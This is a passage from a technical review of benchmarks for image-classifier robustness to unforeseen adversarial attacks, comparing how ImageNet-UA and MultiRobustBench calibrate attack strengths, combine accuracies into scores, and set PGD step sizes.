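| Fog | 128 to 8,192 | 85.8, 83.8, 79.0, 68.4, 67.9, 64.7 | 86.8 |

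At the three smallest sizes, every attack is within four points of L∞. Most of the mismatch comes from the two largest sizes, and it is worst for Fog. At the largest size, a model trained on Fog classifies 64.7% of pictures correctly, compared with 12.9% for L∞. The matching therefore failed for Fog, and it is only rough for Snow and L1. In the code released with the earlier paper, Kang, Sun and colleagues say the ATA values "approximately match" those of L∞, which overstates the match for Fog.

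The stopping rule may explain this. Fog never reduced a trained model's accuracy below 25%, so the doubling presumably ended because people could no longer recognise the pictures. If so, no recognisable amount of fog is as hard for a trained model as the strongest L∞ attack, and a larger ε would not have solved the problem.

On CIFAR-10, Kang and colleagues use a ResNet-56 and stop doubling at 40% instead of 25%, because the dataset has fewer classes. Elastic and L2 attacks need smaller sizes there. L2 sizes run from 40 to 2,560, and ATA falls from 90.1% to 17.3% over that range.

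Calibration takes a lot of compute, but each attack needs it only once. Kang and colleagues estimate that training one ImageNet-100 model takes at least 192 GPU-hours, so training one for each of ten candidate sizes takes at least 1,920. Anyone with a new defence can use the published ATA values and run six tests per attack, each taking about one GPU-hour. The released code includes a script that selects six sizes for a new attack once the attack's designer has measured ATA.

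### Why the reference models have to be robust

Ordinary networks fail too easily to be useful for calibration, although using them would take much less compute. An attack with a large limit may need only a small part of it to fool an undefended model. When Kang and colleagues ran the L∞ attack at ε = 32 on models with increasingly strong defences, the images became more distorted although the limit stayed the same. The same happened with many other attacks, especially a variant of JPEG with an L1 limit, but Elastic was a notable exception.

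A designer who looks only at pictures made against an undefended model may therefore think an attack is subtle and raise its distortion limit. The attack may then ruin pictures when it has to use the full limit against a stronger model.

The paper and OpenAI's announcement differ slightly on where the range should end. The announcement recommends the widest range in which people can still recognise the pictures. In the paper, the largest distortion should either sharply reduce the accuracy of trained models or confuse people. The paper's rule therefore allows distortions at which people also get the pictures wrong, and a model's mistake on such a picture is weak evidence about its robustness.

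### Three levels with no stated rule

The 2023 version of ImageNet-UA drops ATA and tests each attack at three levels. These are the values for the eight core attacks on ImageNet:

| Attack | Low | Medium | High | High divided by low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG (L∞) | 1/255 | 3/255 | 6/255 | 6 |
| Elastic (L2) | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 5 |
| Wood (L∞) | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 3.3 |
| Glitch (L∞) | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.07 | 2.3 |
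| Kaleidoscope (L∞) | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.15 | 3 |
| Pixel (L2) | 3 | 5 | 10 | 3.3 |
| Snow (L2) | 10 | 15 | 25 | 2.5 |
| Gabor (L∞) | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.06 | 3 |

Kaufmann and colleagues give no rule for choosing these values. They describe an extensive search for the most effective step sizes, but they say only that they picked three distortion levels for each attack and that accuracy falls as the level rises.

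The ranges are also much narrower than before. In the earlier version, the largest ε was 256 times the smallest for Gabor, 128 times for Snow, 64 times for Elastic and 32 times for JPEG. In the new version, it is at most six times the smallest for any core attack. Some attacks changed between the versions, so the factors aren't strictly comparable, but the difference is large. Kang and colleagues had shown that narrow ranges can reverse a conclusion, so it would be useful to know why the later version has them. Using three levels does mean the benchmark takes less compute to run, and a user can at least check whether a model's rank holds at all three.

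Attacks at medium distortion also differ in difficulty, and which attack is harder depends on the network. A ResNet-50 trained against L2 attacks classifies 39.7% of pictures correctly under medium JPEG and 0.3% under medium Kaleidoscope. ConvNeXt-V2-huge, a newer and much larger network without adversarial training, scores 0.0% under JPEG and 24.3% under Kaleidoscope. Choosing different values of ε could narrow these gaps for one network but would widen some of them for the other.

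The labels don't carry over between datasets in any obvious way. The ε for medium Snow drops from 15 on ImageNet to 4 on CIFAR-10, which makes sense because an L2 limit covers all the flakes together and a tiny picture has room for fewer. But medium Elastic is 0.25 on both datasets. An ImageNet picture has 49 times as many arrows as a CIFAR-10 picture, so if the attack spreads its distortion evenly, the same ε allows arrows seven times as long on CIFAR-10, and therefore much stronger bending.

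### What the human study checks

Kaufmann and colleagues did use human raters to check whether pictures remain recognisable at the medium level. In the study described in the previous section, raters labelled most attacked pictures correctly but had trouble with Glitch. The paper reports average accuracy of 91.2% on attacked pictures, about four points below the result for unaltered ones, but its figures for the eight attacks average 90.75%, or 92.3% without Glitch.

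All the percentages are multiples of 0.2, which suggests that raters saw 500 pictures per attack. With a sample of that size, chance could move each figure by about two points in either direction. The result for Glitch is far outside this margin, but the small differences among the other seven attacks could be due to chance.

The kinds of error also differ between attacks. With Glitch, raters mostly marked the difficult pictures as corrupted or ambiguous, and they apparently mislabelled only about 4%. With JPEG, they marked only 0.6% as corrupted or ambiguous and apparently mislabelled 6%. With unaltered pictures, they marked 4.2% as corrupted or ambiguous and apparently mislabelled 0.4%. Raters chose "corrupted or ambiguous" more often for unaltered pictures than for those attacked with JPEG, so this option is a poor measure of visible damage. They spent about four seconds on each picture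 and might have corrected some mistakes with a longer look.

The study supports using medium distortion in the main score. If people can label most of the attacked pictures, a model that gets nearly all of them wrong has a real weakness. The study doesn't show that the eight attacks are equally strong, since nobody asked the raters to compare them or to judge how much a picture had changed.

It also covers only the medium level. The low level should be safe, because an attack at medium distortion can produce every picture it can produce at low. This reasoning doesn't extend to the high level, where the limit is twice the medium one for JPEG, Elastic, Wood and Pixel. Glitch already caused problems at medium. A model's errors at high distortion could therefore include many pictures that people can't label.

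Kaufmann and colleagues don't say which model they attacked to make the pictures for the raters. The choice matters because of the earlier finding that many attacks distort a picture more when the model is robust. The sample pictures elsewhere in the paper come from attacks on a standard ResNet-50. If the raters' pictures did too, their task may have been easier than it would have been with pictures from attacks on a well-defended model under the same limit.

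### Twenty strengths and a measured difficulty

In MultiRobustBench, Dai and colleagues test each attack type at twenty evenly spaced strengths, so they have less need to pick a few representative levels. On CIFAR-10, the L∞ limit rises to 0.1 in steps of 0.005, the L2 limit to 2.5 in steps of 0.125, and the limit on LPIPS, the perceptual distance, to 0.5 in steps of 0.025.

Running twenty attacks on every picture would be slow, so Dai and colleagues use a binary search. The first attempt uses a strength near the middle of the range. If it succeeds, the next attempt is weaker, and if it fails, the next one is stronger. About five attempts are enough to find the smallest strength at which the model makes a mistake. They then count how many pictures the model still gets right at each of the twenty strengths. The method assumes that a model fooled at one strength is also fooled at every greater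 one. This holds for a perfect attack, because a larger limit includes all the smaller changes, but an imperfect attack can fail at a larger limit after succeeding at a smaller one.

Evenly spaced strengths put more weight on strong attacks than strengths that double at each step. Roughly 14 of the 20 L∞ strengths exceed the usual limit of 8/255 (about 0.031), compared with two of the six sizes Kang and colleagues used. For L2, 16 of the 20 exceed RobustBench's limit of 0.5. A defence tuned to the usual limits is therefore tested mostly at strengths above them.

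Dai and colleagues list the upper limits without explaining how they chose them. A rough check against the CIFAR-10 calibration by Kang and colleagues suggests that the limits for the three norm balls are fairly similar in difficulty. On the pixel scale from 0 to 255, the L2 range ends at 637.5, almost exactly at a size where ATA is 49.9%. The L1 range ends at 7,650, slightly above a size where ATA is 47.4%. The L∞ range ends at 25.5, between sizes with ATA values of 46.5% and 23.1%. The Elastic range ends at about 1, where ATA is still 58.2% if ε has the same meaning in both benchmarks. The earlier calibration continues to 8, where ATA is 27.8%, so MultiRobustBench leaves out the hardest part of that range.

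To compare strengths across attack types, Dai and colleagues define an attack's difficulty as the error rate of a ResNet-18 trained on that attack. If the network gets 60% of attacked pictures right, the difficulty is 40%, whether the attack bends the picture or changes its colours. They average the accuracy of three training runs to reduce the effect of chance. For each run, they keep the version of the network that did best on the test set, which probably makes the measured accuracy slightly too high.

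This is close to ATA, but Kang and colleagues use difficulty to decide which sizes to test, while Dai and colleagues fix the sizes first and use difficulty to interpret the results. Dai and colleagues' score can handle an attack like Fog, which no choice of sizes would match to L∞, because it can compare a model with the reference network at whatever difficulty the attack reaches. But the score covers only the strengths that were tested, so if the range for Elastic stops too early, it contains no information about stronger bending.

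### Perceptual distance as a common unit

LPIPS could give all attacks the same unit. A designer could measure the LPIPS distance between original and attacked pictures, then set ε for Wood and Snow so that both reach the same average distance. Neither benchmark does this. MultiRobustBench uses LPIPS only to limit its two perceptual attacks, and its designers still had to choose a range. The defences on its leaderboard trained on perceptual attacks used a limit of 1, twice the largest limit in the test.

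If LPIPS matches human judgement better than a norm does, it addresses part of Gilmer and colleagues' objection to L2 distance. But the version in MultiRobustBench relies on AlexNet, which can make mistakes. An attack that searches for the most harmful picture within an LPIPS limit can exploit those mistakes by finding changes that LPIPS scores as smaller than they look to people. LPIPS may therefore be less reliable on pictures made by an optimiser than on ordinary ones.

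Some indirect evidence also suggests that an LPIPS limit covers only part of what the suite tests. On the 100-class version of ImageNet-UA, Kaufmann and colleagues tested a model trained against attacks within a perceptual limit. Its average accuracy over the core attacks was 26.2%, compared with 25.0% for the best model trained on L2 attacks (elsewhere, the paper gives this baseline as 22.6%). We would expect a larger gain if the perceptual limit contained most changes that leave a picture recognisable. The result is only suggestive, because the training may have failed to make the model robust within the limit.

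A more basic difficulty is that LPIPS and the human study measure different aspects of perception. LPIPS estimates how different two pictures look, while the human study tested whether people could still name the object. Heavy snow can make a photograph of a swan look very different without hiding the swan. The visible difference matters to an attacker who has to avoid suspicion. But a pirate streaming a boxing match to viewers who don't mind a cropped picture only needs them to be able to follow the match. Setting equal LPIPS distances would suit the first attacker but could exclude attacks that the pirate could use.

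### Difficulty or perception

Calibrating by difficulty makes results easier to compare across attacks. If a model does well against L∞ but badly against Gabor at similar ATA, the reason is probably that it is weak against Gabor in particular, not that the Gabor setting was unusually harsh. Without calibration, a designer can make any attack look strong by choosing a large enough ε.

However, the measured difficulty depends on how well the attack searches for harmful settings. Kang and colleagues say they are not confident that PGD comes close to the worst case for Elastic, Fog, Gabor and Snow. If the search is poor, trained models look more accurate than they should, ATA rises, and the calibration gives a larger ε, which distorts the images more. This may partly explain Fog's high ATA.

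Difficulty for a model trained on the attack may also be the wrong quantity for calibrating a test of unforeseen attacks. A standard ResNet-50 averages about 12% accuracy over the six sizes of Fog, as calculated from the scores that Kang and colleagues publish, while models trained on Fog average 75%. Fog therefore counts as a mild attack by ATA, even though it is very damaging when the developer doesn't expect it, which is the situation the suite exists to study. An ordinary network would be no better as the reference, because it fails almost completely under many attacks even at small sizes. A mixed set of models trained on other attacks would be closer to that situation, but neither benchmark calibrates this way.

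Human judgement is necessary because a model's wrong answer is evidence of a weakness only if people can still recognise the picture. But recognisability sets only an upper limit on distortion. It doesn't determine how to space the distortion levels below that limit, and two attacks at their respective limits can differ greatly in how much they reduce a model's accuracy.

The two methods therefore work best in sequence, with people first determining the largest acceptable ε for each attack and ATA then guiding the choice of sizes below it. Kang and colleagues came close to this, but they describe no formal study of recognisability. Kaufmann and colleagues ran one, but only for the medium level, and they no longer matched the attacks by difficulty. The human ratings are affordable. Raters received five cents per label, so four labels for each of 500 pictures cost about $100, and testing all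 nineteen attacks at all three levels would cost less than $6,000 in payments to raters. If an attack reaches its largest acceptable ε before it is as hard as the others, as Fog seems to have done, the designers should keep ε there and publish the mismatch alongside the score.

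## How are many accuracies combined into one score?

A full test of one model produces many accuracies. The 2023 version of ImageNet-UA has eight per distortion level, the earlier version uses 36 for its main score, and MultiRobustBench has 180. To rank models, benchmark designers must combine these into one number. They can average the accuracies, divide them by those of a reference model or keep only the lowest, and the choice can change which model ranks first.

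### UA2, a plain average

The 2023 score is the simplest. If $\mathrm{Acc}(A,\varepsilon_A,f)$ is the accuracy of model $f$ under attack $A$ at its chosen limit, then

$$\mathrm{UA2}=\frac{1}{8}\sum_{A}\mathrm{Acc}(A,\varepsilon_A,f),$$

where the sum runs over the eight core attacks. A UA2 of 20% means that if someone attacks a random picture with one of the eight attacks, chosen at random, the model has a 20% chance of giving the right label. The random starting points of the attacks hardly affect the result. Kaufmann and colleagues repeated the test with five random seeds on two ResNet-50s, and the standard deviation of UA2 was 0.1 points for one and 0.04 for the other.

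UA2 gives the eight attacks equal weight and does not adjust for their difficulty, so attacks that produce a wider spread of accuracies have more influence on the ranking. The four ResNet-50s in the main results score between 0.0% and 0.7% under Kaleidoscope, so it barely affects their ranking. Under JPEG, they score between 0.0% and 39.7%.

### UAR and mUAR, relative to a trained reference

The earlier score adjusts for difficulty using ATA, the best accuracy that reference models reach after training on the attack in question. Kang and colleagues define the score of a model $M$ against one attack as

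$$\mathrm{UAR}(A)=100\times\frac{\sum_{k=1}^{6}\mathrm{Acc}(A,\varepsilon_k,M)}{\sum_{k=1}^{6}\mathrm{ATA}(A,\varepsilon_k)}.$$

Here is the calculation for the L∞ attack on ImageNet-100, with real ATA values and an invented model:

| L∞ size | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATA (%) | 84.6 | 82.1 | 76.2 | 66.9 | 40.1 | 12.9 | 362.8 |
| Invented model (%) | 80 | 75 | 62 | 40 | 12 | 1 | 270 |

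The model's UAR is 100 × 270 / 362.8 = 74.4. This is higher than its average accuracy of 45% because the reference models average only about 60%.

The main score, mUAR, is the average UAR over six attacks:

$$\mathrm{mUAR}=\frac{1}{6}\sum_{A}\mathrm{UAR}(A),\qquad A\in\{L_1,\text{Elastic},\text{JPEG},\text{Fog},\text{Snow},\text{Gabor}\}.$$

L∞ and L2 are not among the six because developers so often train on them.

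Dividing by ATA corrects for differences in difficulty that remain after calibration. The six ATA values add up to 356.2 for JPEG but 449.6 for Fog, which never became as hard as the other attacks. A model whose accuracies add up to 270 therefore gets a UAR of 75.8 on JPEG and 60.1 on Fog. A plain average would count the two results the same, although 270 is a much weaker performance against Fog.

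The drawback is that the score now depends on the reference models as well as the model under test. Kang and colleagues recommend using the ResNet-50 values for every architecture, which keeps scores comparable but would in principle let a much better network score above 100. If someone found a better way to train the reference models, ATA would rise and every published UAR would have to fall, even though the tested models had not changed.

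A score of 100 is also hard to reach, because a single model has to match the reference models that ATA selects as the best at each size. Among the six models that Kang and colleagues trained on L∞ attacks alone, the highest UAR against L∞ is 89.1.

UAR depends mostly on the smaller sizes, because accuracies are higher there. The two largest L∞ sizes contribute only 53 of the 362.8 points. A model that matched ATA at the four smaller sizes and got every picture wrong at the two largest would still score 85.4.

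### The mean, the worst attack and the union

All these scores are averages, and an average can hide a complete failure. Two stricter summaries are the accuracy under the worst single attack and the union accuracy, which counts a picture only if the model withstands every attack on it. They always come in the same order:

$$\text{union accuracy}\;\le\;\text{accuracy under the worst attack}\;\le\;\text{mean accuracy}.$$

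If the model gets a picture right under every attack, it also gets that picture right under the worst attack, so the union cannot contain more pictures than the model gets right under that attack. The second inequality holds because the lowest number in a list is never above the average.

Mean accuracy can be much higher than worst-attack or union accuracy. In *New CleverHans Feature*, a report on a library of attack code, Goodfellow (2018) describes a hypothetical defence with error rates of 3%, 11% and 99% under three attacks. Its mean accuracy is about 62%, although its accuracy under the third attack is only 1%. If a researcher added seven more attacks with a 3% error rate, the mean would rise to about 87%, while worst-attack accuracy would stay at 1%. Adding weak attacks can never raise worst-attack or union accuracy.

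To illustrate the other gap, Goodfellow uses two pictures and two attacks, each of which fools the model on a different picture. Accuracy is 50% under either attack, but union accuracy is zero. With 100 pictures and 100 attacks that each fool the model on a different picture, accuracy is 99% under every attack and union accuracy is still zero.

Real results are usually less extreme. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (Maini, Wong and Kolter, 2019) reports a CIFAR-10 model that classifies 48.0% of pictures correctly under L∞ attacks, 64.3% under L2 and 53.0% under L1. The mean is 55.1% and the union accuracy is 47.0%, only one point below the L∞ result, because nearly every picture on which L1 or L2 attacks fool the model is also one on which L∞ attacks do. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* also notes that accuracy under the single worst attack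 is often close to accuracy under the worst attack for each picture. But it is discussing attacks within one threat model, and the sets of pictures on which warps, snow and compression noise fool a model may overlap less.

The choice between mean and minimum can reverse a ranking in ImageNet-UA. These are medium-level results from the 2023 version, in percent:

| Attack | ConvNeXt-V2-large, no adversarial training | ResNet-50, trained on L∞ (8/255) |
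|---|---|---|
| JPEG | 0.0 | 6.9 |
| Elastic | 39.1 | 11.8 |
| Wood | 34.4 | 23.9 |
| Glitch | 21.4 | 14.4 |
| Kaleidoscope | 16.1 | 0.7 |
| Pixel | 15.5 | 5.2 |
| Snow | 4.0 | 15.6 |
| Gabor | 23.1 | 1.2 |
| **Mean (UA2)** | **19.2** | **10.0** |
| **Minimum** | **0.0** | **0.7** |

ConvNeXt-V2-large has almost twice the mean accuracy of the ResNet-50 and does better under six of the eight attacks, but it has the lower minimum because it gets nothing right under JPEG. This difference matters little, since the ResNet-50's minimum of 0.7% is also a failure. Seven of the ten models in the main results have a minimum below 1%. The minimum shows that these models are all easy to break, but it barely distinguishes between them. Their union accuracies must be at least as low as their minimums.

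### MultiRobustBench's competitiveness ratio

Dai and colleagues wanted both an average and a worst case, each adjusted for difficulty. Their competitiveness ratio, or CR, divides a model's accuracy under each attack by a reference accuracy before combining the results:

$$\mathrm{CR}_{\text{avg}}(h)=100\times\frac{1}{|K|}\sum_{P\in K}\frac{\mathrm{acc}(h,P)}{\mathrm{acc}^*(P)},\qquad
\mathrm{CR}_{\text{worst}}(h)=100\times\min_{P\in K}\frac{\mathrm{acc}(h,P)}{\mathrm{acc}^*(P)}.$$

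Here $h$ is the model and $K$ contains the 180 attacks and the case of no attack. In theory, $\mathrm{acc}^*(P)$ is the best accuracy any model could reach under attack $P$, but in practice it is the average accuracy of three ResNet-18s trained on that attack.

For a single attack type, UAR differs from the average CR only in adding up the accuracies before dividing. With the ATA values in the L∞ example as the reference, the six ratios run from 95% at the smallest size to 7.8% at the largest. Their average is 60.8, compared with a UAR of 74.4. The average CR gives a failure at the largest size as much weight as one at the smallest. It also magnifies chance differences at large sizes, where one extra point of accuracy raises the ratio by almost eight points.

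Dai and colleagues object that mUAR gives every attack type equal weight and can still be biased by difficulty. This seems only partly fair. mUAR already divides each attack's total by that attack's ATA, but it still weights the strengths within each attack unevenly.

The benchmark's main result is the gap between average and worst-case CR. Among 16 defended CIFAR-10 models, the highest average CR is 67.76 and the highest worst-case CR is 3.30. The model with the highest average, by Divyam Madaan and colleagues, was trained on L1, L2 and L∞ attacks with extra data, and it classifies 88.87% of unaltered pictures correctly. The model with the highest worst-case CR was trained on perceptual attacks, using a method from earlier work by Dai and two of her co-authors, and it classifies 72.47% of unaltered pictures correctly. The three models with the best worst-case CRs rank fourth, fifth and sixth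 by average CR.

### The stability constant

MultiRobustBench also reports how abruptly accuracy changes between attacks of similar difficulty. Dai and colleagues give the example of a model that trained on L2 changes up to 0.50 and then meets changes of up to 0.51. Its accuracy should barely move. Their stability constant is

$$L_\alpha(h)=\max_{P_1,P_2}\frac{|\mathrm{acc}(h,P_1)-\mathrm{acc}(h,P_2)|}{|s(P_1)-s(P_2)|},$$

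where $P_1$ is an attack from training (or no attack), $P_2$ is any attack in the test, and $s$ is difficulty, the error rate of the reference network. Only pairs whose difficulties differ by at most $\alpha=3\%$ count. If a training attack has a difficulty of 30% and an unforeseen one 32%, and the model's accuracy falls from 60% to 20%, this pair gives 40 / 2 = 20. Lower values are better.

The published constants are far higher, from 458 to 5,823 for the 15 models that trained on attacks. Accuracy can change by at most 100 points, so if both quantities are in percentage points, the constant of 1,901 for the leader on average CR must come from two attacks whose difficulties differ by about 0.05 points or less. Three training runs are unlikely to measure difficulty that precisely, so two attacks with almost equal measured difficulty can give a huge constant by chance. Dai and colleagues also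 found that changing α, to 1% for example, generally left the constants unchanged, which fits the explanation that such near-ties produce them.

The constant also depends on what the model trained on, so Dai and colleagues compare only models with the same training attacks. The lowest value, 1.75, is for the only model that did not train on attacks. Every comparison for this model starts from unaltered pictures, and few attacks are close enough to those pictures in difficulty to count.

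### Worse than random guessing?

Dai and colleagues conclude that, in the worst case, all 16 models perform worse than random guessing, which gives 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10's ten classes. The figure of 3.30 is a ratio, not an accuracy, but the claim still holds after converting it. Because the reference accuracy can't exceed 100%, the model gets at most 3.3% of pictures right under the attack that produces this ratio. If the reference accuracy is 50%, the model gets about 1.7% right.

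Even so, guessing is a strange standard for a worst case, because no attack can influence a random guess. A program that guesses keeps its 10% accuracy at every attack strength, so its worst-case CR is at least 10. A program that always answers "cat" would do equally well, and would lead the table by a wide margin if the rules did not exclude models with zero gradients. In one experiment, Dai and colleagues saw the worst-case ratio fall sharply early in training, which they explain by saying that an untrained network is essentially guessing and becomes vulnerable as it learns. The comparison therefore shows that some attack succeeds almost completely against each model, but not that the models are less useful than guessing.

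The range of strengths also affects the worst-case ratio, which is determined by a single bad result among the 181 cases. Many of the tested strengths exceed those used in training. Extending the range can only lower the ratio or leave it unchanged.

Dividing by the reference accuracy gives some protection against unreasonably strong attacks, since a ratio of 3.3 means that a small network trained on the attack did about thirty times as well as the tested model. The protection fails when the attack reduces the reference network to guessing, because that network still gets 10% while a model that the attack fools completely gets a ratio of zero. This is probably not the main reason for the low scores, since trained models still did much better than 10% at roughly comparable strengths in the CIFAR-10 calibration by Kang and colleagues.

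Warping attacks are a more likely reason. The highest average ratio of any model is 38.48 over the twenty strengths of Elastic, and 50.35 for StAdv, the other warping attack. When Dai and colleagues trained further models on perceptual attacks, Elastic largely determined how their worst-case ratios changed. The worst-case table may therefore mainly rank models by their resistance to warping.

The order at the top is also fragile. The three leading ratios are 3.30, 3.04 and 2.47. Dai and colleagues report that this order reverses if they instead divide the lowest accuracy by the lowest reference accuracy. For example, suppose the reference gets 80% under a mild attack and 20% under a strong one, while model A gets 8% and 6%, and model B gets 40% and 4%. The lowest ratio is 10 for A and 20 for B, so B wins. The other method gives 30 for A and 20 for B, which puts A first.

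### Many adversaries or one who chooses

A mean is the right summary when a model faces many adversaries who use different methods and do not adapt to its weaknesses. The weights should then match how often each attack occurs, and the ranking can depend heavily on them. With equal weights, ConvNeXt-V2-large has a mean accuracy of 19.2%, compared with 13.9% for a ResNet-50 trained on L2 attacks. But under the JPEG attack, the ResNet-50 scores 39.7% and ConvNeXt-V2-large scores 0%. The ResNet-50 would have the higher mean if JPEG made up more than about 23% of the attacks, instead of one in eight, and the other seven shared the rest equally.

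The mean is also useful to researchers because an improvement against any one attack raises it, whereas a minimum stuck near zero gives them little guidance.

The mean is too optimistic if a single attacker can find out which attack works. Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, say that the mean shows the trade-off between attack types most clearly but is not the best measure of security. *Position: Towards Resilience Against Adversarial Examples* (2024) makes the same point and adds that the attacker may also apply several changes in sequence, a case that neither the minimum nor the union covers.

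The minimum accuracy applies if the adversary must use the same attack on all pictures, and the union accuracy applies if they can choose a different attack for each one. An adversary with a copy of the model can do this by trying every attack on a picture and sending only the one that works. Goodfellow notes that choosing this way is harder when the attacker can't see the picture in advance and has little time, or when the service bans accounts that seem to be testing attacks. *RobustART* (2021), a benchmark of network designs and training methods, uses the union rather than a simple average and reports it for several sizes of attack.

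Dai and colleagues object that union accuracy doesn't account for how difficult each attack is. If even the best possible model can only guess under one of the attacks, no model's union accuracy can exceed chance. This is a good reason to prefer a ratio when comparing research methods. It matters less to someone deciding whether to rely on a classifier, because an attacker can still use an attack that no model can withstand.

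### Whole curves

A single score also doesn't show how accuracy changes with attack strength. A robustness curve shows this for one attack type by plotting accuracy against ε. To draw it, researchers can search for the smallest change that fools the model on each picture. The curve's height at ε is the share of pictures for which that change is larger than ε.

Curves of accuracy against distortion limit can cross, so the ranking of defences can depend on the limit chosen. In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) used AutoAttack to rank defences at different limits. On CIFAR-10, 17 defences moved by at least five places when the L2 limit changed, and on ImageNet all ten moved by at least two places when the L∞ limit changed. *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective* (2020) recommends whole curves as the standard tool for comparing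 classifiers, but warns that they take a great deal of computation for large datasets.

Most of the scores in this section are rough areas under such curves, and the spacing of the attack strengths determines how much each part of the curve counts. *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness with Expected Viable Performance* (2023) describes another measure, ARA, which is the area between the model's curve and the flat line of a random guesser. This is a fairer comparison with guessing than one that uses only the model's worst result, because it also counts the attack strengths at which the model does well.

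Scionis and colleagues propose a newer score, the Defense Optimality Index. At each distortion size, they take the highest accuracy that any tested model reaches. These values form a frontier, and the index measures how far a model's whole accuracy curve lies below it. The index doesn't require training reference models, but a strong new entry can raise the frontier and worsen the scores of all the others. They apply the index only to norm-ball attacks.

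Curves of accuracy against ε cannot be plotted on one graph when a suite has many attack types, because ε has a different unit for each type. The MultiRobustBench website therefore also plots a model's accuracy under each attack against the accuracy of the reference network trained on that attack. This shows whether a low average comes from moderate weakness against every type or from total failure against one or two.

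## What step size and how many steps make an attack strong?

All the scores described so far combine accuracies under attack, each of which is only an upper bound on robust accuracy. The better the attack searches, the tighter the bound. Someone who runs PGD has to choose the step size, the number of steps, the starting point, the loss and whether to target a particular wrong label. The two versions of ImageNet-UA make these choices differently. For Snow and Elastic in the 2023 version, it isn't clear that the search can use all the distortion the limit permits.

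### The PGD update

At each step, PGD changes the attack's settings $\delta$ according to

$$\delta_{t+1}=\Pi_\varepsilon\big(\delta_t+\alpha\,d_t\big).$$

Here $\alpha$ is the step size, $d_t$ is the direction in which the loss rises, and $\Pi_\varepsilon$ returns the result to the permitted range. If $g_t$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to $\delta$, the usual choices are

$$d_t=\operatorname{sign}(g_t)\ \text{ for } L_\infty,\qquad d_t=\frac{g_t}{\|g_t\|_2}\ \text{ for } L_2.$$

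With an L∞ limit, each step moves every setting up or down by exactly $\alpha$, and the projection clips it to $[-\varepsilon, \varepsilon]$. With an L2 limit, the whole step has length $\alpha$, and the projection shrinks $\delta$ to length $\varepsilon$ if it is longer.

Both formulas discard the length of the gradient because it is a poor guide to how far to move. The standard loss is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigns to the correct label. When this probability is close to 1, the gradient is close to zero, so an attack that moved in proportion to the gradient would hardly change the pictures where the model is most confident.

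### Steps that are too short or too long

Suppose an attack can vary a single setting from −8 to 8, the loss peaks at 6, and the model mislabels the picture only if the setting is from 5 to 7. An attack that starts at 0 and takes ten steps of 0.4 stops at 4 and fails. With steps of 1, it succeeds at the fifth step. With steps of 4, it moves to 4, then to 8, then back to 4, and keeps jumping over the range where it would succeed. More steps would help the attack that uses steps of 0.4, but not the one that uses steps of 4.

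Long steps do less harm if the loss keeps rising all the way to the edge of the allowed region, because the projection then stops the attack where the loss is highest. If the loss were linear across the L∞ ball, a single step of size ε would find the worst point. The fast gradient sign method, an early attack, takes only this step. PGD takes many smaller steps because the gradient changes along the way.

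A standard result for convex functions describes the trade-off. If the best point is a distance $D$ from the start and no gradient is longer than $G$, then after $T$ steps the average gap between the loss reached and the best loss is at most

$$\frac{D^2}{2\alpha T}+\frac{\alpha G^2}{2}.$$

The first term is large when the steps are too short to cover the distance, and the second is large when they are so long that they overshoot. The sum is smallest at $\alpha=D/(G\sqrt{T})$. With $D=\varepsilon$ and gradients scaled to length one, this gives a step size of $\varepsilon/\sqrt{T}$. Kang and colleagues use this rule for most of their attacks, citing the same theory. The rule is a sensible starting point, but it has no guarantee here because a neural network's loss isn't convex.

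A simpler check is to multiply the step size by the number of steps. This product, which we can call the attack's reach, is the farthest the attack can travel if each step has length $\alpha$. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2020) uses steps of 0.15ε in most experiments, and its white-box attacks take 20 steps when it plots accuracy against ε, so their reach is three times the limit ε. Kang and colleagues' rule gives a reach of $\sqrt{T}\,\varepsilon$ for $T$ steps, or about 3.2ε for 10 steps and 14ε for 200.

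### Starts, restarts and targets

PGD usually starts at a random point, because the gradient at the original picture may lead to a poor local peak. A random start may also leave the attack further to go. Torchattacks, an attack library, gives an example with an L∞ limit of 8/255 and ten steps of 1/255. If the most damaging value for a pixel change is +8/255 and it starts at −8/255, it needs 16 steps to get there. With starting values spread evenly over the range, ten steps are too few for about 37% of the pixels to reach the edge the attack is pushing them towards. The library's default for L2 is ten steps of 0.2 with a limit of 1, so the steps can cover twice the limit in total.

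Restarts repeat the attack from new random points and count a picture as broken if any run succeeds. Low variation between random seeds is weak evidence that restarts are unnecessary. Suppose that for every picture a run succeeds 30% of the time. Over thousands of pictures, each run then gives an accuracy very close to 70%, yet five runs together reduce it to about 17%. UA2 barely changed between the seeds that Kaufmann and colleagues tried, and Kang and colleagues saw only minor differences when they repeated part of their tests with other seeds. These results show that the scores are repeatable, but not how many more pictures the attacks would break with several starts.

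An untargeted attack raises the loss on the correct label and succeeds if the model predicts any wrong label. A targeted attack lowers the loss on one chosen wrong label. When an untargeted attack gets stuck, trying several promising targets can help. Using a single random target usually makes the attack weaker, because it is harder to make a model label a terrier as an espresso maker than as another breed of dog.

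### The earlier recipe: 200 steps towards a random label

Kang and colleagues give each picture one random wrong label as its target, both in training and in testing. The accuracies they report are therefore probably higher than they would be under an untargeted attack. Part of this effect cancels out in UAR, since the ATA values in the denominator come from the same kind of attack.

Training uses 10 attack steps, or 30 for Elastic because it is harder to optimise, and testing uses 200. Training uses fewer steps to save computation. Each attack step needs about as much computation as an update of the network's weights, so training with a 10-step attack takes about 11 times as much computation as normal training, and a 200-step attack would take about 201 times as much. Using 200 steps would raise the minimum training time for one ImageNet-100 model from 192 GPU-hours to roughly 3,500.

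Fog, Gabor and Snow use a different step size, $\sqrt{0.001/T}$ for $T$ steps, because ε doesn't limit their settings in this version. The step size is 0.01 for the 10-step training attack and about 0.0022 for the 200-step test attack. Over all its steps, the test attack can move the settings by 0.45, about 4.5 times as far as the training attack's 0.1. The same factor applies to the other PGD attacks trained with 10 steps, but ε limits their training and test attacks to the same range.

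An example in the released code, *advex-uar*, runs an L∞ attack at ε = 16 with 100 steps of size 1, whereas the paper's rule would give a step size of 1.6. The difference is unlikely to matter much, since 100 steps of size 1 can cover a total distance of more than six times ε.

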